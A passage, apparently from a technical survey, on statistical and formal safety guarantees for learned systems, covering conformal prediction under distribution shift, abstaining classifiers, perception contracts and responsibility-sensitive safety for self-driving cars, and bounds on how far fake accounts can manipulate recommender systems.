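where x is the new input. The new input gets a share too, with w(x) on top, and the method treats its score as infinite. For a 1% error target, the threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 99%.

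One test of weighted conformal prediction used 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the true values without a shift in the data and 82.2% with one. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%. The researchers could use the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

Weighting the calibration cases reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². If 10 of 999 calibration cases are at night, the full set counts as only about 215 cases. A new night image then carries about 2% of the total weight itself. That weight is assigned to an infinite score, so the remaining weight falls short of the 99% needed for a 1% error target, and the system has to return every label. It needs at least 1,980 calibration cases before it can give a useful answer at night with that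 target.

The guarantee also requires covariate shift and a calibration distribution that could produce every kind of input met in use. Weights are easy to get for a change in the share of night driving, but hard to estimate for camera images in general. Retraining a model on reweighted data is riskier still. Ben David and colleagues proved that two tasks can have available data that look the same, yet reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

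### Abstaining

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies algorithms that can abstain but must never give a wrong answer. An opponent may choose the inputs. Each time the algorithm abstains, it receives the right answer (possibly with noise), and the total number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit.

The simplest such algorithm keeps a list of every rule that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on a new input, it gives their answer. Otherwise it abstains and is told the right answer, which eliminates at least one rule. With M possible rules, it abstains at most M − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. For 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the algorithm can predict fights without error while abstaining at most 379 times, although there are about a million possible groups of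 patrons.

Avoiding all errors can require a very large number of abstentions. Suppose a rule requires some subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions to hold. An algorithm that may guess learns such a rule with at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need on the order of a million abstentions. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the limit of M − 1 abstentions for M candidate rules is astronomically large. The guarantee also requires the correct rule to be on the list of candidates from the start.

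Allowing a few errors makes the problem easier. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, start with n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled ones from any other distribution Q. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
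3. Abstain from now on wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier is left.

This works because the correct rule is itself one of the classifiers in the search. If h were still wrong on many of the new examples it accepts, the correct rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely does so on fresh examples from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, it errs on at most 2ε of inputs from Q and abstains on at most ε of inputs from P, where

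ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension. For a linear classifier with nine inputs, d is 10. A million examples of each kind then limit errors to 6.8% and needless abstentions to 3.4%, at 95% confidence. These are weak limits for such a small model, and they can't get much better. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some problems, no algorithm can bring errors and needless abstentions together below a constant times √(d/n). Making the limit ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as much data.

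The theorem limits abstentions only on familiar inputs, because abstaining on nearly all new inputs is sometimes right. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for each input never changes. Rejectron needs a batch of unlabelled images from the new conditions, since an opponent could otherwise find one mistake and keep repeating it. A fleet could collect such a batch before it starts service in a new city, but a car that drives into sudden fog has no time to collect one.

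Step 2 is also hard to compute in general. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms, which require the training data to have a known and convenient distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended them to more complex rules, and in some cases the running times are close to those of ordinary learning.

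### Testing the new data before use

A manufacturer may prefer a single decision about whether the model is fit for a new city. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, designed algorithms for this. They take labelled training data and unlabelled new data, and either return a classifier or reject the new data altogether. They have to meet two conditions with high probability:

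- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs follow the training distribution, the algorithm accepts.

A general method compares the averages of the inputs, their squares, and products of several inputs between the two data sets, and rejects if any differ too much. Suppose the correct rule lies between two polynomials that are close on the training data. The average squared gap between them is a combination of such averages, so if the averages match, the polynomials are also close on the new data, and a low training error carries over to the new data.

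The number of averages limits the method, because it grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs, as in the aircraft networks, have 125 products of up to four factors, while a 224 × 224 colour image has about 11 billion products of just two. The proofs also mostly assume that training inputs follow a normal or other simple distribution, which camera images don't. If no rule fits both data sets perfectly, the error bound includes λ again, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of that order.

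*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the approach to neural networks and to numerical predictions. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues considered the case with no assumption about the training distribution. They showed that any efficient algorithm for rejecting whole data sets can be converted into one that abstains on individual inputs. An efficient method, even for linear classifiers, would therefore also solve a learning problem that had been open for decades. Linear classifiers become efficiently learnable if, before receiving the new data, the algorithm can request labels for inputs it chooses. In driving, that might mean staging scenes on a test track.

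Completeness, as defined above, also permits an algorithm to reject a harmless change. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a version in which the algorithm must accept whenever the two distributions are close.

### Adjusting during use

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, needs no assumption about how the data change. The method adjusts its threshold after every prediction. Let α be the target error rate, α_t the rate the system aims for at step t, and e_t either 1 (if the returned set left out the true label) or 0. Then

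α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

where γ sets the speed of adjustment. After an error, the system aims for a lower rate and returns larger sets. If α_t falls below 0, it returns every label and can't err, so α_t can never drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. It follows that after T steps the average error rate differs from α by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.005 and ten images a second, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points after an hour, for any sequence of images.

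*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, because it covers only the average over the stream. For example, suppose the target error rate is 1% and a car drives on an easy road for 17 minutes, or 10,000 images, without an error. During that time, α_t rises from 0.01 to 0.51. The car then enters a dark tunnel, where the true label has a bad score in every image. Each error lowers α_t by only 0.00495, so the system can leave out the true label more than 100 times in a row, for about ten seconds, while the average error rate remains almost exactly 1%.

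The method also needs the true label after each prediction, which is usually unavailable in a car. It is a better fit for a recommender that predicts whether someone will finish a video, since the label arrives within minutes and a bad prediction does little harm.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Runtime monitors are the usual way to decide when a car should abstain. Many are out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much each input differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Borg and colleagues' braking system uses such a detector as its second learned component.

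A detector can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. It may easily recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume but miss a partly hidden one in an ordinary street. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images can also raise frequent false alarms. At ten images a second, one that wrongly rejects 1% of familiar images raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Theory gives limited support to detectors of unfamiliar data because their developers can't sample everything unfamiliar. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and proved that detection can't be learned in several settings. Overlap is one difficulty, because no detector can tell an unfamiliar object from a familiar one if both produce exactly the same image. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions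 behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by no longer requiring one sample size that is sufficient in every case. Several problems that were impossible under the stricter requirement become learnable, but a manufacturer may not be able to tell in advance how many images will be enough.

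### Abstention needs a safe fallback

A recommender that abstains can show the newest videos instead, with little harm. A self-driving car that abstains at 70 km/h and brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² needs 6.5 seconds and 63 metres to stop. It has to keep steering and detecting people the whole time, possibly in the conditions that made it abstain.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to tasks that take a sequence of actions, such as driving. The algorithm learns from recordings of an expert that include the expert's actions, and from recordings in the new environment that leave the actions out. It drives with one policy, compares it at each step with a few others that fit the same training data equally well, and stops as soon as one of them would take a different action. With enough recordings, it rarely stops in the training environment and does almost as well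 as the expert in the new one. Longer trips don't require more recordings if the possible penalties per trip stay the same.

However, the theorem counts only the costs before the stop. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard, but the mathematics treats pulling over as free. A bound on the total risk has to include it:

risk ≤ P(answers wrongly) · (harm of an error) + P(abstains) · (harm of the fallback)

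The earlier example of a driverless car allowed one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. One miss in ten was fatal, so this meant one death in 100,000 encounters. If the car abstained in 3.4% of encounters, deaths during the fallback alone would use up that allowance unless they occurred less than once in 3,400 uses. To show by testing that the fallback was this safe, engineers would need more than 10,000 uses without a death, in the kinds of conditions that trigger it.

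## Can self-driving perception be given a safety guarantee?

Nobody can prove that a camera-based detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels which images show a pedestrian. A program that checked images against such a specification would itself be a perfect detector.

The rest of the car is easier to describe, because a controller works with a few physical quantities such as speeds and distances. Researchers therefore split the guarantee in two. Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, g(x) the quantities the controller needs, and y the perception system's estimate of them. Then

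y = g(x) + v

where v is the perception error. The first part of the guarantee is a proof that the car stays safe as long as v stays within some bound. The second part is statistical evidence that v does stay within it. Pixels matter only for the second part, which needs labelled test data but no formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

### A rule for following distance

The best-known proof of the first kind comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules in mathematical form. The simplest rule is about not hitting the car in front. It assumes that the front car may brake at up to b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes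 at b_min or harder. If the rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. A car that starts with a safe gap, and responds as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes too small, never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously, and extends the proof to executable code.

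The proof does not hold if the front car brakes harder than b_max. If the front car stopped instantly, for instance by hitting a wall, the car behind would need a gap of 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such parameters, because very cautious values would make normal traffic impossible.

The RSS guarantee also covers only collisions that the car causes. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car could hit them without breaking the rules. The rules also let the car assume that nobody hidden behind a parked vehicle will run out unreasonably fast, so it could injure someone who does without violating the specification.

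The formula uses true distances and speeds, but the car has only estimates. A safety margin can easily cover small errors. If perception overestimates the gap by up to 5%, the car can treat any estimate below 42.4 metres as unsafe. If it overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the car needs another 2.4 metres of gap. But no margin helps if perception misses the front car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), on the mean time between failures of automated vehicles, says that RSS can make up for planning errors only if perception is free of error.

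### Which perception errors matter

A small measurement error can lead to a completely different decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car has to start braking at 3 m/s² immediately if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the roadside. An error of 5 metres, or 3.3% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two positions.

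They therefore judge sensing by the decisions it leads to. Let Q(s, a) be the quality of action a in the true situation s, π(s) the best action in that situation, and ŝ the situation as the car perceives it. Sensing is probably approximately correct if

Pr[Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The car chooses an action nearly as good as the best one, except with a small probability δ. This definition applies to comfort. Safety is measured by counting two kinds of mistake: a miss, where a dangerous situation looks safe, and a ghost, where a safe situation looks dangerous.

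A detector that places a truck slightly too far away is more likely to cause a crash than one that places it slightly too near, but ordinary benchmarks can give both the same score. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that penalises a detector for leaving the near side of an obstacle uncovered. In simulated driving, this score's correlation with the collision rate was 0.93, compared with 0.70 for the usual measure, mean average precision.

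### Three sensors and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most 10⁻⁹ safety-critical sensing mistakes per hour. By the 3/n rule, confirming this rate by direct testing would take 3 billion hours without a mistake. They propose building three subsystems on different technologies, such as camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and following the majority. The combination then makes a mistake only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at the same time.

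Let p be the probability that one subsystem misses a danger in an hour, and also the probability that it reports a ghost. Assume that two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together with probability at most c·p², where c = 1 if they are independent. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so

P(safety-critical mistake) ≤ 6·c·p²

With c = 1, p can be as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Each subsystem then needs about 230,000 hours without a mistake, which is 13,000 times less than the direct test.

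The argument depends entirely on c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support it with examples but no measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, and the reverse is true of cameras. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect it to cause different errors, with the camera missing objects and the lidar detecting ones that aren't there. The subsystems must also stay separate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that a car that combines all its sensors into a single picture of the world may be unable to drive safely once there is mud on the camera lens.

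### How correlated are the failures?

Consider two channels that each miss a pedestrian with probability p, in a car that brakes if either channel detects one. If ρ now stands for the correlation between their failures, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

For p = 10⁻⁴, even a slight correlation removes most of the benefit:

| Correlation | Probability that both miss | Improvement over one channel |
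|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 times |

Measured correlations between neural networks' errors are much higher than 0.01. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photos. The correlation between their errors was 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different architectures hardly changed it. Training them on different data reduced it for letters from 0.71 to 0.58, but also made each network less accurate. The paper's figures imply that the two networks were both wrong on about 6.5% of the letters in either case, so the lower correlation brought no benefit. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the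 average correlation to zero, but this also made them less accurate.

These were small networks given the same images, and they differed from each other far less than a camera differs from a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the expected savings in testing. They caution that their findings don't directly apply to real combinations of camera, lidar and radar.

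Sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to neural networks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies the faults of sensors that observe a car's surroundings. Low sun may blind a camera and leave the radar unaffected, as the independence argument assumes. But software faults can freeze or delay the sensor data before the car combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally. The classification doesn't include correlations, so it shows how joint failures can arise but not how often they do.

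A manufacturer could try to measure the correlation in its own cars, but that takes about as much data as the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a correlation no higher than p takes roughly 2.7/p² trials at 95% confidence. For p = 10⁻⁴, that is 270 million encounters, compared with 300 million for testing the complete system. The number is so large because a joint failure has a probability of about 10⁻⁸, and testers can't learn much about such a rare event from a few thousand encounters. Redundancy very probably makes a car safer, but the claim that it reduces the testing needed to prove safety depends on an assumption that takes almost as much testing to check.

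### From one image to an hour of driving

The probability of an error also grows with driving time. Suppose the perception error exceeds its bound in one image in 100,000. At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 images, so the probability of at least one such error is at most 36,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.36. This calculation, called a union bound, adds the probabilities for each image and holds whether or not the errors are independent.

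If the errors were independent, the exact probability of at least one would be 0.30, so the union bound would be fairly accurate. If they come in runs of ten, because a pedestrian stays partly hidden for a second, the probability is only about 0.036. But each run leaves the car without a valid estimate for a second, during which it travels 20 metres at 72 km/h.

For a union bound to put the error probability below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the error probability per image would have to be under 2.8 × 10⁻¹². Showing this through error-free testing takes 30 million hours, so working image by image takes exactly as long as testing the whole system against the same hourly limit.

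Most perception errors are harmless because there is nothing nearby to hit. *MTBF Model for AVs* counts an error as a possible cause of a collision only if it occurs in a critical driving situation. If only ten images an hour are critical, the union bound falls from 0.36 to 10⁻⁴. This assumes that errors are no more frequent in critical situations than elsewhere, but some critical situations are also harder to perceive, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car.

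### Perception contracts

A perception contract states which perception outputs are acceptable in each true state. For the two cars with a safe gap of 40.4 metres, assuming the rear car knows both speeds, the contract could require the estimated gap to be between 90% and 105% of the true gap. The controller brakes whenever the estimate is 42.4 metres or less. When the true gap shrinks to 40.4 metres, the highest estimate the contract allows is 42.4 metres, so the car brakes in time. The 90% limit prevents unnecessary braking when the true gap is more than 47.1 metres.

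In general, engineers need four things:

1. A set R of safe states that a good controller never has to leave.
2. A contract M, which assigns to each true state x the set M(x) of allowed outputs.
3. A proof of correctness: from any state in R, and for any output in M(x), the controller's action keeps the car in R.
4. Evidence of conformance: the real perception system's output is in M(x) for every state in R and every environment covered, such as a range of weather conditions.

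Together, these imply that a car that starts in R stays there. The proof covers only the controller and the car's motion, which can be described by equations. The fourth item contains everything difficult about the camera, and engineers usually have to establish it with data.

While driving, the car can also use the contract to work out which true states are compatible with its perception output. In the example, an estimate of 44 metres means the true gap is between 41.9 and 48.9 metres. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) have the controller act as if the riskiest compatible state, here a gap of 41.9 metres, were the true one. They prove that this keeps the car in R if perception conforms to the contract and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

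The researchers tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle, using one neural network to detect the vehicle and another to detect the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six weather conditions and three controllers. The researchers trained another network to find the compatible states, using 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs collected during three hours of simulated driving.

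| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect, with true values from the simulator | 54 |
| Learned | 9 |
| Learned, with correction | 42 |

All nine scenarios that were safe without correction had clear skies. The other five weather conditions were deliberately extreme, so 9 out of 54 isn't a typical success rate. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened those trips by only 2.8% on average. In each of the remaining 12, the logs showed that the true state was at some point outside the set the network had predicted, which violated the theorem's assumption.

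Such violations were common. On test data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so it was wrong about once in 11 cases. A theorem that assumes perfect conformance doesn't guarantee safety for such a system, although engineers can use it to identify what to improve.

The results also varied with the controller. With the same perception networks and bad weather, the correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios for one steering method but only 6 of 15 for another. A controller influences which states the car enters, and therefore which images the camera records next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected this effect to be minor for any reasonable way of driving, and proposed validating perception on recordings of human drivers. The CARLA results suggest that a manufacturer should repeat the check with its own controller, though the difference may instead be because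 the same errors affect some controllers less.

### Following every possible path

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system could get into, one time step after another, and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Suppose a car corrects half of its estimated distance from the lane centre at each step. If its true offset is x and the estimate is off by v, the next offset is

x − ½·(x + v) = ½·x − ½·v

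If the car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre and the error is at most 0.3 metres, the offset is at most 0.25 metres after one step, 0.275 after two, and never more than 0.3. A car with 0.5 metres of free space on each side therefore provably stays in its lane. With an error limit of 0.6 metres, the bound is 0.4 metres after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.55 after three, so the proof fails because the bound exceeds the free space.

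The analysis therefore needs tight error limits that hold for a whole trip. Conformal prediction can derive a limit from past errors, but applying it separately at each time step again requires a union bound. For a 95% guarantee over 100 steps, each step needs 99.95% confidence, which requires at least 1,999 recorded trips and produces very wide limits.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into regions and compute a separate error limit for each, because perception is worse in some states than in others. In the lane example, the error might be at most 0.3 metres when the car is within 0.4 metres of the centre and at most 0.6 metres when it is farther out. A single limit would have to be 0.6 metres everywhere. With two regions, the analysis shows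 that the car never gets far enough from the centre for the larger limit to apply.

An optimisation procedure chooses the regions and divides the permitted failure probability among them, so that the guarantee still covers the whole trip. When the possible states span several regions, the analysis has to follow each case separately, and the number of cases can grow very quickly. The method merges overlapping cases, which makes the result slightly less precise but keeps the computation manageable.

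They tested the method on two systems. One was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to get up a hill, using images for perception. The other was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar. In both cases, the method produced significantly smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method whose error limits varied with time. The guarantee applies only to trips whose starting states and perception errors follow the same distribution as those in the recorded trips.

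*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses error bounds of this kind to design the controller itself. A pretrained vision network and a learned projection reduce each camera image to a few numbers, with an error bound that depends on the robot's state. An optimiser then plans a path and rules for correcting deviations from it, so that the robot stays within its safety limits for every error the bound allows. The path may include a detour to give the camera a more informative view.

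They tested this with images of at least 512 × 512 pixels on a simulated car with 4 state variables and a simulated quadrotor with 10, and then on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. In the hardware tests, the robot was safe more often with this method than with the others they tried. They estimated the error bounds from data, and the guarantee holds only while the real errors stay within those bounds.

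These methods have trouble when a detector misses the vehicle ahead, because no useful error bound covers a missed detection. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model detection as a random process that switches between detecting and missing the vehicle, with added noise. For a simplified, linear model of the car, they prove a limit on the average squared deviation from the desired motion. This limit accounts for misses but supports only a weak safety claim. For example, if the root-mean-square deviation in the gap between vehicles is 1 metre, the limit guarantees only that the probability of a deviation of 10 metres or more at any given moment is at most 1%.

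### A simple controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, a complex controller, which may be a neural network, drives most of the time. A monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could still bring the car to safety if it took over now, and switches to that controller before it is too late. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complex one. The RSS distance can serve as the monitor's rule, with braking as the fallback.

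The weakness is that the monitor also has to perceive the road. If it uses the same detector as the main controller, it will miss the same pedestrians. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design in which several different AI models each produce a list of objects and a voting mechanism resolves disagreements. As a backup, the car can switch to a separate perception path that doesn't use AI.

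BMW used a form of runtime assurance in a production car with Personal Pilot L3, which let drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a main channel combined data from all the sensors and planned a comfortable ride, while separate channels each computed a safety constraint from a single sensor. If the car violated two or more of these constraints, it switched to a safe fallback path.

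One example is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which a car might encounter once in 50 hours. If one collision in ten causes severe injury, and the limit for severe injuries is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car can fail in at most one encounter in 2 million. Confirming that directly would take 6 million encounters without a failure. With three independent channels and a majority vote, each channel could fail about once in 2,400 encounters and the car would still meet the limit. Confirming that rate for a channel would take about 7,300 encounters without a failure. But if the failures of each pair of channels have a correlation of 0.01, the combined failure rate could be 25 times the allowed rate.

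BMW's framework includes a step for analysing dependence between the channels. It also accounts for the fact that late detection may still reduce the speed of a collision, and uses simulation to estimate the remaining risk. The result is a careful engineering estimate based on field data, experiments and expert judgement, not a proof that the car is safe. A motorway traffic jam is also a much easier domain than a city street full of pedestrians.

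By comparison, Miao and colleagues, Geng and colleagues and Leeman and colleagues tested their methods only in simulators or on small robots.

### Driving without a separate perception output

All of these proofs need a perception output y to compare with the truth. An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands, so it may not produce such an output. Engineers can still test how often the car crashes, but they can't write a contract for a distance estimate if the model doesn't produce one.

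Many recent end-to-end models produce detections and maps as intermediate results. Liao and colleagues retrained one of them, SparseDrive, with an extra penalty for errors on the near side of obstacles, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. Better intermediate detections can therefore make such a model safer, but they don't guarantee safety, because a neural network still plans the path and could plan an unsafe one even when the detections are correct.

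Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, see this as a reason to keep the modules separate. Their system passes explicit probabilities from perception to prediction and on to planning. It had no collisions in simulated encounters at a junction, compared with collision rates of 36% for a planner that ignored uncertainty and 10% for one that built risk limits directly into its optimisation. The guarantee is narrower than this result suggests, because the system plans around the other driver's most likely manoeuvre and takes no avoiding action if the estimated collision probability is 1% or less.

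A manufacturer could also let an end-to-end model drive and have separate safety channels monitor it, as BMW's safety channels did with its main channel. The proof would then apply to the monitor and the fallback, whatever the end-to-end model did. But the safety channels would need their own perception, and the manufacturer would still have to show how often those channels miss a pedestrian.

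## Can a recommender be made provably resistant to fake accounts?

Someone who wants to promote a video can study a recommender and choose ratings accordingly, so a guarantee has to hold whatever ratings the attacker enters. The bound of 4k/(n + k) stars for average ratings holds for any ratings, but most videos have too few honest ratings for it to help much. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* (2009) that often only 0.1% to 1% of a site's honest users vote on a given item. If 1% vote, an attacker with 100,000 accounts can outvote them on any site with fewer than 10 million honest users.

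The site usually doesn't know how many accounts the attacker controls. These accounts can coordinate, imitate honest users, and rate honestly for months before giving false ratings. Some may belong to real people who sell their votes. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), mention a side market where customers could pay for votes on the news site Digg.

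### Copying a victim's ratings

Many recommenders look for users with similar tastes, called nearest neighbours, and predict that a person will like what those neighbours liked. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2018) analyses a simple version, in which the similarity of two users is the number of items on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. To predict a user's rating of an item, the recommender finds the most similar user who has rated it and copies that rating. If several users tie, it averages their ratings.

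Suppose the recommender has to predict whether Ana will like a target video:

| User | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Target video | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | like | dislike | like | dislike | ? | |
| Ben | like | dislike | like | not rated | dislike | 3 |
| Carla | like | dislike | dislike | dislike | dislike | 2 |
| Dev | dislike | like | like | dislike | like | 0 |
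| Fake account | like | dislike | like | dislike | like | 4 |

Without the fake account, Ben is Ana's nearest neighbour and the recommender correctly predicts that Ana will dislike the video. The fake account copies all of Ana's ratings, so it becomes her nearest neighbour and the prediction changes to "like". If Ana rates more videos, the attacker can copy those ratings too.

Yan and Van Roy prove that a longer rating history doesn't always help. In their example, half of the profiles are fake. Each fake profile copies an honest one and fills in its gaps with false ratings. Every other prediction is then wrong by a third of the rating scale, however many items the user has already rated.

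They contrast this with methods they call linear. A linear method learns a probability distribution over complete sets of ratings. If a share r of the profiles is fake, the learned distribution is a mixture, with weight 1 − r on what the method would learn from the honest profiles alone and weight r on what it would learn from the fake ones. The mixture therefore gives any set of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest profiles alone would give it. It follows that over a user's first n ratings

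average distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

where distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the fake profiles. The bound shrinks with n because each wrong prediction is evidence that the user is unlike the fake profiles, which reduces their weight in the next prediction.

If 10% of the profiles are fake, the bound implies that the share of correct predictions over a user's first 22 ratings falls by at most 5 percentage points, for example from 80% to 75%. If 99% are fake, the same limit holds over the first 921 ratings. Yan and Van Roy also tested the methods on Netflix ratings from 4,000 users, mixed with as many as 4,000 fake profiles. A linear method's distortion stayed below the bound, but a nearest-neighbour method's was far above it.

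The bound assumes that the user's tastes follow the distribution learned from honest profiles, and it limits only the average distortion over all items. An attacker targeting one video can concentrate all of the distortion on it. With 10% fake profiles, the bound then allows the video's predicted rating to shift by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Influence that has to be earned

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, which they introduced in 2007, keeps a separate account of each rater's effect on each user who receives recommendations. Take a rater called Raj and a user called Uma:

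1. When Raj rates a video, the system records how much his rating changes the prediction for Uma.
2. When Uma later rates the video herself, the system checks whether Raj's change made the prediction better or worse, and by how much.
3. The system limits Raj's influence on the next prediction so that the damage he could do is at most the total improvement he has brought so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

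Raj can therefore make Uma's predictions worse by at most c/n overall, and an attacker with n accounts can do at most c of damage in total. For example, if c is 1 unit of prediction error and n is 1,000, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.001. An account that behaves well for a year gains influence and can then use it to lie, but Uma has already benefited by almost as much as she loses. An account gains little influence by repeating what others have said, because the system only counts how much a rating changes the current prediction.

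This protection also makes the system ignore much of what new honest raters contribute. A rater with more credit can move predictions further and so earn more credit faster, so credit can grow exponentially. The number of doublings from c/n to full influence is proportional to log(n/c), and Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of this order. With c = 1, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles the bound on the loss.

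They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. The attack behind this lower bound uses accounts that guess at random. An informed rater looks much like a lucky guesser until the system has seen many ratings from both, so limiting the damage from guessers means limiting informed raters too. The information lost grows without limit as n does. A recommender that resists an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore all honest ratings.

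The guarantee has two important gaps. It covers only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction, but a false rating can also distort the algorithm's predictions for later items. It also limits only net damage, so an attacker can build up credit on many videos and use it all to do damage on one.

### Unlimited accounts over time

DSybil, the system that Yu and colleagues designed, tolerates an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, as long as no more than M of them vote on any one item. Items are either good or bad for a given user, and a vote always means "good". The system keeps a separate trust value for each voter from the point of view of each user, such as Alice. All voters start at zero. In each round, Alice wants one item from a set, for example one of today's news stories:

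1. If the voters for some item have a combined trust of at least c, the system recommends that item. Otherwise it recommends one at random.
2. If a randomly chosen item turns out to be good, the system doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. Before that, voters with no trust share a starting amount of c/2.
3. If an item turns out to be bad, the system halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

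Trust doesn't change when Alice likes an item that already had enough trust behind it, so fake accounts can't earn trust by voting for obvious favourites. Each time trusted voters lead Alice to a bad item, they lose at least c/2 of trust between them.

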